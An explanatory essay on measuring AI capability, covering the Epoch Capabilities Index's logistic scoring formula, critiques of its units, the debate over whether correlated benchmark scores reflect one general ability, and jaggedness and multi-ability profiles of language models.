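The method rests on one formula for the score of a model on a benchmark:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

- $C$ is the model's capability.
- $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models. When $\alpha$ is high, a small gain in capability takes a model from a very low score to a very high one.
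- $\sigma$ is the **logistic curve**, which is shaped like a stretched S. It is nearly flat close to 0%, steep in the middle and nearly flat again close to 100%.

Because the curve is flat at both ends, a score of 1% or 99% gives little information about a model. For example, a weak model and a much weaker one both fail almost everything on a hard test.

Solving the formula for $C$ turns a score $s$ into a capability:

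$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The odds of success are the share of questions a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 2, and two models score 50% and 80% on it. Their odds are 1 and 4, whose natural logarithms are 0 and 1.39. Dividing the difference by the slope puts the second model 0.69 units ahead. A third model that scores 95% has odds of 19, which puts it another 0.78 units ahead. The 15-point gain from 80% to 95% therefore adds slightly more units than the 30-point gain from 50% to 80%.

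### Linking benchmarks that no model has shared

An index can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as other models' scores link their tests. For example, an easy test and a hard test might both have a slope of 1. An old model has taken only the easy test, and a new model has taken only the hard one. Each scores 50%, so each model's capability equals the difficulty of its test. A third model has taken both tests, scoring 73% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. That puts it 1 unit above the easy test and 2 units below the hard one, so the hard test is 3 units harder. The new model is therefore 3 units more capable than the old one.

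Real slopes are unknown, so one connecting model would not be enough. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. They included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, and the public index does the same.

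The computer estimates all the values together, so a model's value can change when results for other models are added, as Epoch AI acknowledges. An average of the model's own percentage scores would stay the same.

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. The capability estimates also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of task that models can complete, which was not part of the benchmark data. The typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. This is decent evidence that one number carries a lot of information about a model.

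### Pinning the scale

Many sets of numbers fit the same scores equally well. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, and GPT-5 2.65.

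For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the anchor is the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 index points. The zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 125.8 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists that model at 167, the highest value on the index at the time. This is a gain of 17 points over GPT-5 in about 13 months, or roughly 0.7 of the paper's units. A gain of that size would lift a model from 50% to 67% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and from 50% to about 95% on one with a slope of 4.

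### Specialists and uneven models

A specialised model can score low on the index even if no other model beats it in its own field. For example, on four benchmarks with the same difficulty and a slope of 1, a specialist might score 95% on one and 27% on each of the others, while a generalist scores 50% on all four. The single capability value that best fits the specialist's scores predicts their average, 44%, so the specialist ranks below the generalist. If the index used only the specialist's best benchmark, the specialist would be almost 3 units ahead.

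The weights also depend on which benchmarks exist. Ho and colleagues explain that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves makes it count about twice as much, even though no questions were added. To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, they dropped some at random, 100 times. The yearly gain of the best models stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the runs, compared with 0.55 for the full set. The overall trend therefore doesn't depend on just a few benchmarks, but dropping benchmarks at random can't show what the whole collection lacks.

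Ho and colleagues write that "AI capabilities cannot be fully described by a single number". They assumed one number for simplicity, to see how far it would go. Epoch AI calls the assumption "over-simplified" in its plain-language explanation of the method. The method's prediction errors support this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. A principal component analysis of nearly the same data also found a second pattern in the scores besides general capability.

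Epoch AI's separate indices for single fields recover some of this detail. They use the same scale as the general index, so a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model that scores 160 overall.

### Where the units come from

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear and says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis argued in August 2026 that the index can't support this claim because its units come from the choice of curve.

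For the three models above, the logistic curve makes the step from 80% to 95% slightly larger than the step from 50% to 80%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which would make the step from 80% to 95% only half as large as the other. The two versions fitted the real scores about equally well, accounting for 86% and 87% of the variation, so the data gave no reason to prefer either set of units.

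Lewis considers this a fairly small problem, since a different curve would change the details of the chart much more than its broad shape. He is more worried about the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. It implies, for example, that a rise from 27% to 50% reflects about the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95% on every test. Without this assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models, because the curves could be bent to cancel out any stretching of the capability scale.

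Even a shared curve doesn't settle the units. Define a model's strength as $S = e^C$ and a benchmark's resistance as $T = e^D$. The original formula then becomes

$$\text{score} = \frac{S^\alpha}{S^\alpha + T^\alpha}$$

This is just as simple and predicts exactly the same scores. But when $C$ rises by 0.55 a year, $S$ grows by 73% a year. The same benchmark results can therefore be described as capability rising in a straight line or as capability growing exponentially, and no further results of this kind could show which is right.

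Lewis's argument does not change the ranking, because $S$ and $C$ put the models in the same order. It also explains a puzzling result in the paper. When Ho and colleagues added earlier data, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, although many people had found the later step less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that the early data were too sparse. Lewis replies that the sizes of these steps are by-products of the method, so there is no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

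### A straight line and an exponential

The best-known alternative to the index is the time horizon, published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete 50% of the time. On a chart with a linear scale, time horizons rise at an accelerating rate, while the best index scores rise in a nearly straight line, so a reader could expect either explosive growth or steady improvement depending on which chart they saw.

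Yet the charts are nearly the same picture. Ho and colleagues found that one converts into the other:

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

With the time in minutes, this gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Every 0.19 units of capability doubles the time horizon, so a linear rise in capability corresponds to an exponential rise in time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that each doubling corresponded to roughly 5 index points.

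Time horizons are measured in hours and minutes, which are real units with a true zero, but they aren't units of capability. Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He thinks the exponential growth in time horizons probably reflects how people work, since the time a person needs for a task grows very quickly as the task gets harder for them.

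A sudden change of speed is more robust to rescaling than the shape of the line, because any smooth rescaling multiplies the speeds just before and just after the change by the same factor and so preserves their ratio. For instance, moving from $C$ to $S$ would not remove the acceleration of 2024. But a change in the tests could have produced that acceleration. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared at about the time developers began releasing reasoning models. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. If the formula doesn't fully correct for that, steady progress could look like acceleration. The time horizon shows a similar speed-up, but Lewis suspects that a change in its mix of tasks distorted the trend in the same way.

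He admits that the evidence is far from conclusive, because the slopes would look the same if the index had corrected for the new tests properly. Ho and colleagues give a separate reason for caution. They estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast in 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as their detection threshold. On simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

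### Replies to Lewis

Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, drew little outright disagreement on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader wrote that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with him. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's description of its scale as linear, although Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not be linear in index points.

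Another reader objected that temperature is less simple than Lewis made it seem. A gas thermometer and one based on electrical conductivity can each give a scale that looks linear, but the two agree only at the points where their makers calibrated them to match. Even on the Kelvin scale, one degree near absolute zero matters far more to someone building a quantum computer than one degree at room temperature. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a scale on which equal steps matter equally for every purpose, because temperature doesn't meet that standard either. It is a weaker defense of the index, because physicists have a theory that explains why different thermometers disagree, and nobody has a similar theory for benchmarks.

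The same reader recommended narrower questions, such as how likely a model is to help a terrorist make a virus, or to solve a problem that takes a skilled person a week. These probabilities have clear units. Lewis thinks that economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress. A reader who liked using revenue noted that if Anthropic's revenue stayed on its current trend, it would equal that of the rest of the world economy in about three years. Dollars are good units, so the absurd result comes from extending the trend, which is a separate problem from the one Lewis raised.

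The most practical suggestion was to recalculate the index with different curves, or with only benchmarks older than the models they score, and check whether the 2024 acceleration remains. Lewis guessed that it would survive a change of curve and shrink only slightly with the older benchmarks. He would not take that result as proof that the acceleration was real, but he would count its disappearance under a different curve as much stronger evidence against it.

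## The argument from correlated benchmark scores

One number can summarise many benchmarks fairly well because models that do well on one of them usually do well on the others. Defenders of the single-quantity view often go further and infer that the models have a general ability. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Models' scores on different benchmarks correlate positively with one another.
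2. One weighted sum of the scores accounts for most of the differences between models.
3. Therefore, one underlying ability makes models better or worse at all of these tasks.

Both premises are about scores, and the evidence for them is good. The conclusion is the causal claim, which would explain the scores, but several other things would explain them too.

Psychologists have had the same argument about people for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on other kinds, and he proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, was the cause. Psychologists call it a **positive manifold** when all the tests in a set correlate positively. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes two meanings of *g*. One is a statistical regularity in test scores, which even Spearman's critics mostly accept.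 The other is a real mental capacity that causes the regularity, and many psychologists doubt that it exists.

### What a principal component is

Statisticians often use principal component analysis to find out how well one number can summarize many scores. They rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread, give each test a weight, and add up each model's weighted scores. The **first principal component** is the weighted sum that accounts for the largest share of the variation between models. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the largest share of the remaining variation.

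If $K$ tests all correlate with one another at the same positive value $r$, the share of the first component is

$$r + \frac{1-r}{K}$$

The first component accounts for 81% of the variance in 12 tests that correlate at 0.79, compared with 8% for 12 unrelated tests. High correlations therefore guarantee a large first component. The premise that a weighted sum captures most of the variance mostly restates the premise that the scores correlate, so someone who has accepted one shouldn't count the other as fresh evidence for a common cause.

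### How closely the benchmarks agree

Epoch AI publishes rank correlations between benchmarks, which compare the order of the models on two tests and ignore the size of the gaps between their scores. Among benchmarks where every pair had at least five models in common, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, so the subject of a test makes fairly little difference to the ranking.

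This supports the ordering claim, though less strongly than 0.73 may suggest. If the scores on both tests follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that the tests rank about 23% of model pairs in opposite orders. For two unrelated tests, the figure would be about 50%. Many of the pairs ranked differently will be models of similar strength.

Rankings are especially unstable near the top. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, many of them slight variants of a few base models. They estimated each model's general strength from its answers to individual questions, adjusting for who submitted it and how developers tuned it. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the published one, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed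 in the top tenth.

Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind its index, using benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the twelve benchmarks that mattered most, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. Few models had scores on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar cases, which may have made the scores look more alike than they are.

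The second component was barely larger than would be expected from random data. It had positive weights for tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work by itself, and negative weights for tests of video, visual physics and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Other studies have found larger shares for the first component or factor, often with fewer benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer reports 90% for 19 models on five. The usual figure for people is 40% to 60%. But these samples mix weak old models with strong new ones, which raises the correlations, just as giving the same exams to six-year-olds and adults would. The larger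 shares therefore don't show that models have more general intelligence than people do.

Krakauer argues that the common component has since weakened, explaining 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. The later figure comes from four models, too few to confirm statistically that a second factor had appeared.

### Zhu's structural and predictive tests

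A larger and more recent sample still has a dominant component. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, with 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variation.

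Four of the benchmarks are meant to resemble paid work, such as producing professional documents or handling requests at a bank. Zhu tested in two ways whether these "economic" benchmarks measure something that a general score misses.

The structural test used factor analysis, which is similar to principal component analysis but uses only the variation that benchmarks share. Zhu kept a factor only if it was larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. The first factor passed easily, but the second measured only 0.91, compared with 1.57 for random data. The economic benchmarks therefore formed no factor of their own.

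Zhu extracted three factors anyway to see how dominant the first was, and it accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. After Zhu adjusted for release date, the three factors corresponded roughly to practical work, academic knowledge and hard physics, and they correlated with one another at up to 0.72. Other researchers have kept three or eight factors in similar data, partly because they used different rules for deciding how many to keep.

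For the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either a single index (the average of the other scores) or three factors. The index explained 77% of the variation in the hidden economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement in squared error was small but probably not due to chance, at 0.037 with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The three factors also predicted scores better on average for the eight benchmarks unrelated to paid work.

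Those figures come from linear methods, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by cut-off values. With these, the single index predicted better than the three factors, by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods were less accurate than the linear ones even when they used only the index, so the linear result is stronger evidence. Still, a forecaster can't assume that a more detailed profile will predict better, especially with only 96 examples to learn from.

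The structural and predictive results are compatible. In a sample this small, a second pattern must be fairly large to count as a factor, but even a weak pattern can slightly improve a forecast.

The structural result gives the ordering claim some support, because one dominant factor means that the benchmarks rank models in mostly the same order, but it doesn't show that reversals are rare. The prediction claim requires that the rest of the profile add little, and the increase from 77% to 81% comes close to meeting that condition.

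However, when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed in the data. Zhu did not try hiding all four at once, which would have been closer to forecasting performance on a new kind of task. Predictions for individual models can also be far from the actual score, even when many of their other scores are known. On GDPval, a test of professional work, Grok 4.3 in its non-reasoning setting scored 1.14 standard deviations above what Zhu's three factors predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored well below the prediction for it.

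### Adjusting for release date

Release date could make benchmark scores correlate, just as age makes foot size correlate with reading ability in a primary school. Older children have bigger feet and have also had more lessons. Later models beat earlier ones on almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers several years, even if developers did separate work to improve each score. Epoch AI warns about this in its own correlations. Its data on METR's time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will come out in the same order on nearly any test.

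To adjust for release date, a researcher fits a trend line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeps only each model's distance from the line. A model that scores 60% when the trend line is at 50% gets +10. The researcher then repeats the analysis with these distances in place of the scores.

When Zhu did this, the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are consistent with no drop or with one twice as large. With only one entry per base model, the drop was 24.1 points.

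Similar adjustments on older data left much of the agreement in place. The share of variance explained by Krakauer's first component fell from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead of date. On 19 language tasks, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

The shared trend matters to anyone choosing between current models. If two tests correlate at 0.79 and release date accounts for half of the variation in each, the correlation among models from the same month would be only about 0.58. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two tests would rank about 30% of pairs of those models in opposite orders, compared with 21% of pairs in the full sample. A general score is therefore better for comparing this year's models with those of two years ago than for choosing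 the best of this month's models.

Adjusting for date can't settle the causal claim in either direction. If a single ability had risen steadily over the years, removing the trend would also remove most of that ability's effect, so a large drop in the correlations would not be evidence against it. If the correlations remain, the reason may only be that some developers have bigger budgets than others at any given time.

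### Many abilities behind one component

Epoch AI describes a contingent world in which each ability takes separate work. Scores rise together there because developers try to raise their scores on the same benchmarks, the ones they know customers and journalists look at. Krakauer points out that this feedback has no equivalent in the testing of people.

Overlap between tests can also produce this pattern, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 in reply to Spearman. Suppose models have 100 small, unrelated skills, all equally important, and each benchmark draws on 60 of them at random. Two benchmarks will share 36 skills on average, which gives a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6. With 12 such benchmarks, the first component would account for about 63% of the variation, even though there is no general ability. Real benchmarks do overlap, since nearly all of them require a model to read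 instructions, keep track of details and give its answer in the right form.

Thomson's explanation falls between Epoch AI's two worlds. A developer who improved one of the 100 skills would raise scores on about 60% of benchmarks and leave the rest unchanged. AI models may well fall in between too, with some skills that help on almost every task and others that help on only a few.

The results from Hardy and colleagues look like such a mixture. Their preferred statistical model has a strong general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with the number of parameters, so size may be the common cause. But models with signs of instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask, scored higher on the factor for following instructions and lower on the factor for a test of informal reasoning. Developers could not make this trade in the strict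 version of the deep world, where they can only raise or lower everything together. However, Hardy and colleagues compared existing models rather than running an experiment, so the people who tuned their models may also have differed in other ways.

### Telling the deep world from the contingent one

Epoch AI gives a historical example of each world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played better than any person but could do nothing else, as one would expect in the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep world better, because they learned to predict text from largely unsorted web pages and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

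Epoch AI treats the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on tasks that models carry out on their own, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' large purchases of specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since a developer who could raise one general ability would have less reason to pay for separate data on law and accounting. But training on that data might improve performance well beyond the fields it covers.

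To test this, Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models haven't seen in training and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general component. In the deep world they should, even though no developer has worked on that benchmark. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Tests that the best models fail also attract more attention, which could make exceptions to the general pattern seem more common than they are.

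The study by Haznitrama and colleagues comes close to this. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: Raven's matrices, which involve completing a visual pattern; a search for tokens hidden in boxes; and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without notice. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks. That fits the deep world, although with only ten models the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.97.

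In the same study, however, scores on the image version of Raven's matrices had almost no correlation with the standard average (0.09). They correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns, though only six models had scores on both. Reasoning about images may therefore be partly separate from whatever the standard benchmarks measure in common. The high overall correlation is also less conclusive than it seems, because all three tests are well known and developers with large budgets may have trained their models on similar puzzles.

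An experiment on a single model would be more informative than further correlations. A developer could train one copy of a model on programming alone, leave another copy as it was, and compare the two on chemistry, law and image tasks. The trained copy would do better on all of them if the correlations reflect a single underlying capability, but would improve only at programming if they result from how developers happen to build models. Comparing finished models from different companies is a poor substitute because they differ in size, data, budget and age all at once.

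Even in the contingent world, Epoch AI expects developers to keep raising scores on every benchmark as long as they can get the right data and enough compute.

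## The argument from uneven capability profiles

Correlations between benchmarks leave out how models compare with people, and much of the best-known evidence for the profile view is about that comparison.

**Jaggedness** is the unevenness of a system's abilities compared with the human pattern. Morris and colleagues credit the term to a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on AI and the productivity of knowledge workers. The study found that how hard people found a task had little to do with whether AI could do it. Hans Moravec had already described this unevenness in 1988, when he noted that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and a great deal for perception.

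People are also better at some things than others, but a model with typical human strengths and weaknesses would count as smooth.

### Measuring jaggedness

Morris and colleagues propose an index with three steps:

1. Take the model's score on each task, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation (the typical distance of a person's score from the average). A result of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation better than the average person.
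2. Clip the results, for example at 3 and −3, so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't swamp everything else.
3. Take the standard deviation of the clipped results across tasks.

In symbols, if $z_i$ is the clipped result on task $i$, $\bar{z}$ the average of these results and $N$ the number of tasks, the **jaggedness index** is

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

It is 0 for a model that is equally far above or below people on every task, and it can't exceed the clipping limit. Morris and colleagues illustrate it with two of Google's models and two tests, the AIME mathematics competition and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

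| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to show how the method works. The newer model looks both more capable and smoother, but this proves nothing about models in general. With two tasks, the index is half the gap between their scores, so a different pair of tasks could give almost any result.

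The tests also have ceilings. A perfect score would be worth 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore had about five times as much room to improve on the puzzles as in mathematics, and a much better model would almost certainly look smoother. A model with perfect scores on both would still have a jaggedness of 0.47.

Jaggedness also depends on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics scores are relative to experts and the puzzle scores to ordinary adults. If the mathematics scores were also relative to ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3, and their jaggedness would be 2.01 and 1.26.

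### How strong correlations and jaggedness fit together

Language models could have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have uneven capability profiles, as a small example shows. The ADeLe Team, researchers who profile AI models on 18 abilities, calls it "inconsistent" to accept both claims.

Suppose each model has a single level of capability, and its score on a task is that level plus an offset that depends only on the task. The offsets for three tasks are +2, 0 and −2 human standard deviations, and three models have levels of 0, 0.5 and 1.

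| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Jaggedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1.63 |
| Middle | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.63 |
| Strong | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1.63 |

Every pair of tasks correlates perfectly across the models, and the first principal component accounts for all of the variation between them. Yet each model is very jagged, because its three scores differ from their average by 2, 0 and −2, giving a standard deviation of 1.63. The ordering claim is true of the three models but false once the average person is included, because that person scores 0 on every task, which is lower than all three models on the first task and higher than all three on the third.

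The ADeLe Team's better point is that factor analysis can only find abilities on which models differ. If every model in a sample lacks an ability, the analysis won't detect it. In the example, the offset of −2 doesn't affect the correlations. So a large first component and jaggedness are equally poor evidence against each other.

The offsets differ somewhat from model to model, as with the Claude models that do well at office work and less well at advanced mathematics. These differences matter to a buyer choosing between models, while an employer deciding which tasks to move from people to AI needs to know the offsets that models share. The strong form of the profile view depends on both kinds of unevenness, but most of the striking examples of jaggedness are evidence only for the shared kind.

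### An index with four abilities

The Epoch Capabilities Index fits poorly when its data include people. Its formula gives every benchmark a positive slope, so a person or model with higher capability should score higher on every benchmark. On ARC-AGI-1, people average 64.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, skilled people without training in the field score 22%, which is slightly worse than guessing, and the best model scores 94.6%. Many models and people show this reversal between the two benchmarks, and no single capability value for people can fit both results.

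In September 2026, researchers published an extension of the index that gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The test-takers include nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. The expected score on a benchmark is

$$\text{score} = c + (1-c)\,\sigma(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + a_3\theta_3 + a_4\theta_4 - d)$$

Here $c$ is the score from guessing, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$ are the test-taker's abilities, $a_1$ to $a_4$ are how much the benchmark draws on each, $d$ is its difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the original index. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that draw on them most exclusively:

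- **Fluid intelligence:** abstract puzzles, such as ARC-AGI.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** science questions and advanced mathematics, such as GPQA and FrontierMath.
- **Agentic capabilities:** long tasks that a model carries out by itself, such as software projects.
- **Legacy QA:** older question-answering tests, most of which models have nearly mastered.

In science, the best models rank above every group of people, though the researchers attribute this more to breadth of recall than to skill at research. In fluid intelligence, the models have probably passed average adults but not experts.

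Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many sets of abilities fit such sparse data equally well, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. The researchers therefore added two assumptions. The first is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, with similar rules for other groups of people. The second is that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last, although the data can outweigh this assumption.

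With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same axes, but six gave one placement of people on them and four gave another. In those four, models are still below average adults in fluid intelligence, and people rank much lower on agentic tasks than in the other six. The forecast dates for models to overtake experts also differ between the two groups. In a version with three abilities and the same assumptions, the axes themselves varied between runs.

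The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability version did. This is good evidence that a single axis can't describe both people and models, but weaker evidence that models alone need four. The comparison included people and the tests they find easy, so part of the improvement must come from them. One of the four abilities, Legacy QA, may also be an artifact of when tests were run. The benchmarks that best define it have no results for models released after mid-2024, so it partly reflects when those tests were popular.

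### What an average can hide

In the four-ability formula, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. Anyone who wants to turn a profile back into a single score also has to choose whether strong abilities can make up for weak ones.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten areas of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test scores. Each area contributes up to 10 points to an AGI score out of 100. As percentages of full marks in each area, the results were:

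| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **AGI score** | **27** | **57** |

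A model that scored 57% in every area would have the same total score as GPT-5, which scores full marks in mathematics but zero in memory storage, the ability to learn new things from experience and retain them. The first model could do almost any job at a mediocre level. GPT-5 would do some jobs very well but fail at one that depends on remembering last week's conversations, unless someone built a separate system to store them.

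Scores in the ten areas are also capped at 100%, the level of a well-educated adult. A model that proves new theorems gets the same mathematics score as one that only matches that adult, so the score can show weaknesses but not superhuman strengths.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to letting strengths make up for weaknesses in this way. He replaces the plain average with a family of averages that depends on a number $p$:

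$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores in the $n$ areas. When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more, and in the limit only the lowest score counts. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, so the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores, takes its place.

| $p$ | Type of average | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
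|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | In between | 40 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati's arithmetic average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total from Hendrycks and colleagues. His final score is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which comes to 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5.

These results depend heavily on how one treats zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. Using 1% of full marks would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16 to about 39 and its final score from 24 to about 36. GPT-5's zero is in memory storage, and it is hard to know whether its ability there is closer to 1% of an adult's or to a millionth.

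Fourati also calculates the effect of raising memory storage from 0 to 30% with nothing else changed. The plain average would rise by 3 points, and his final score from 24 to about 55. Whether such a large rise in the final score is reasonable depends on how much the other abilities need memory. It makes sense for a personal assistant, but not for a system that checks proofs, which can start afresh each time. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires all ten abilities to work together, and cites research in which weak working memory limits people's reasoning. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics with 40% in working memory, which makes it hard to assume that this finding carries over to AI.

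He also points out that GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This comparison adds little, because a percentage on a puzzle test and a percentage of an adult's abilities are on different scales.

### Predicting success on single questions

A profile is more useful than an average if it improves predictions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, tested this on 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They defined 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o rated each question's demand on each scale from 0 to 5 or above, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right.

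These profiles can explain results that look contradictory. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that all supposedly test mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical question in the easiest benchmark requires a level of no more than 2 on any of these scales, while the hardest benchmark requires around 4 and sometimes 5. The benchmark on which it scored 59.1% requires less reasoning than the one on which it scored 61.8%, but more scientific knowledge.

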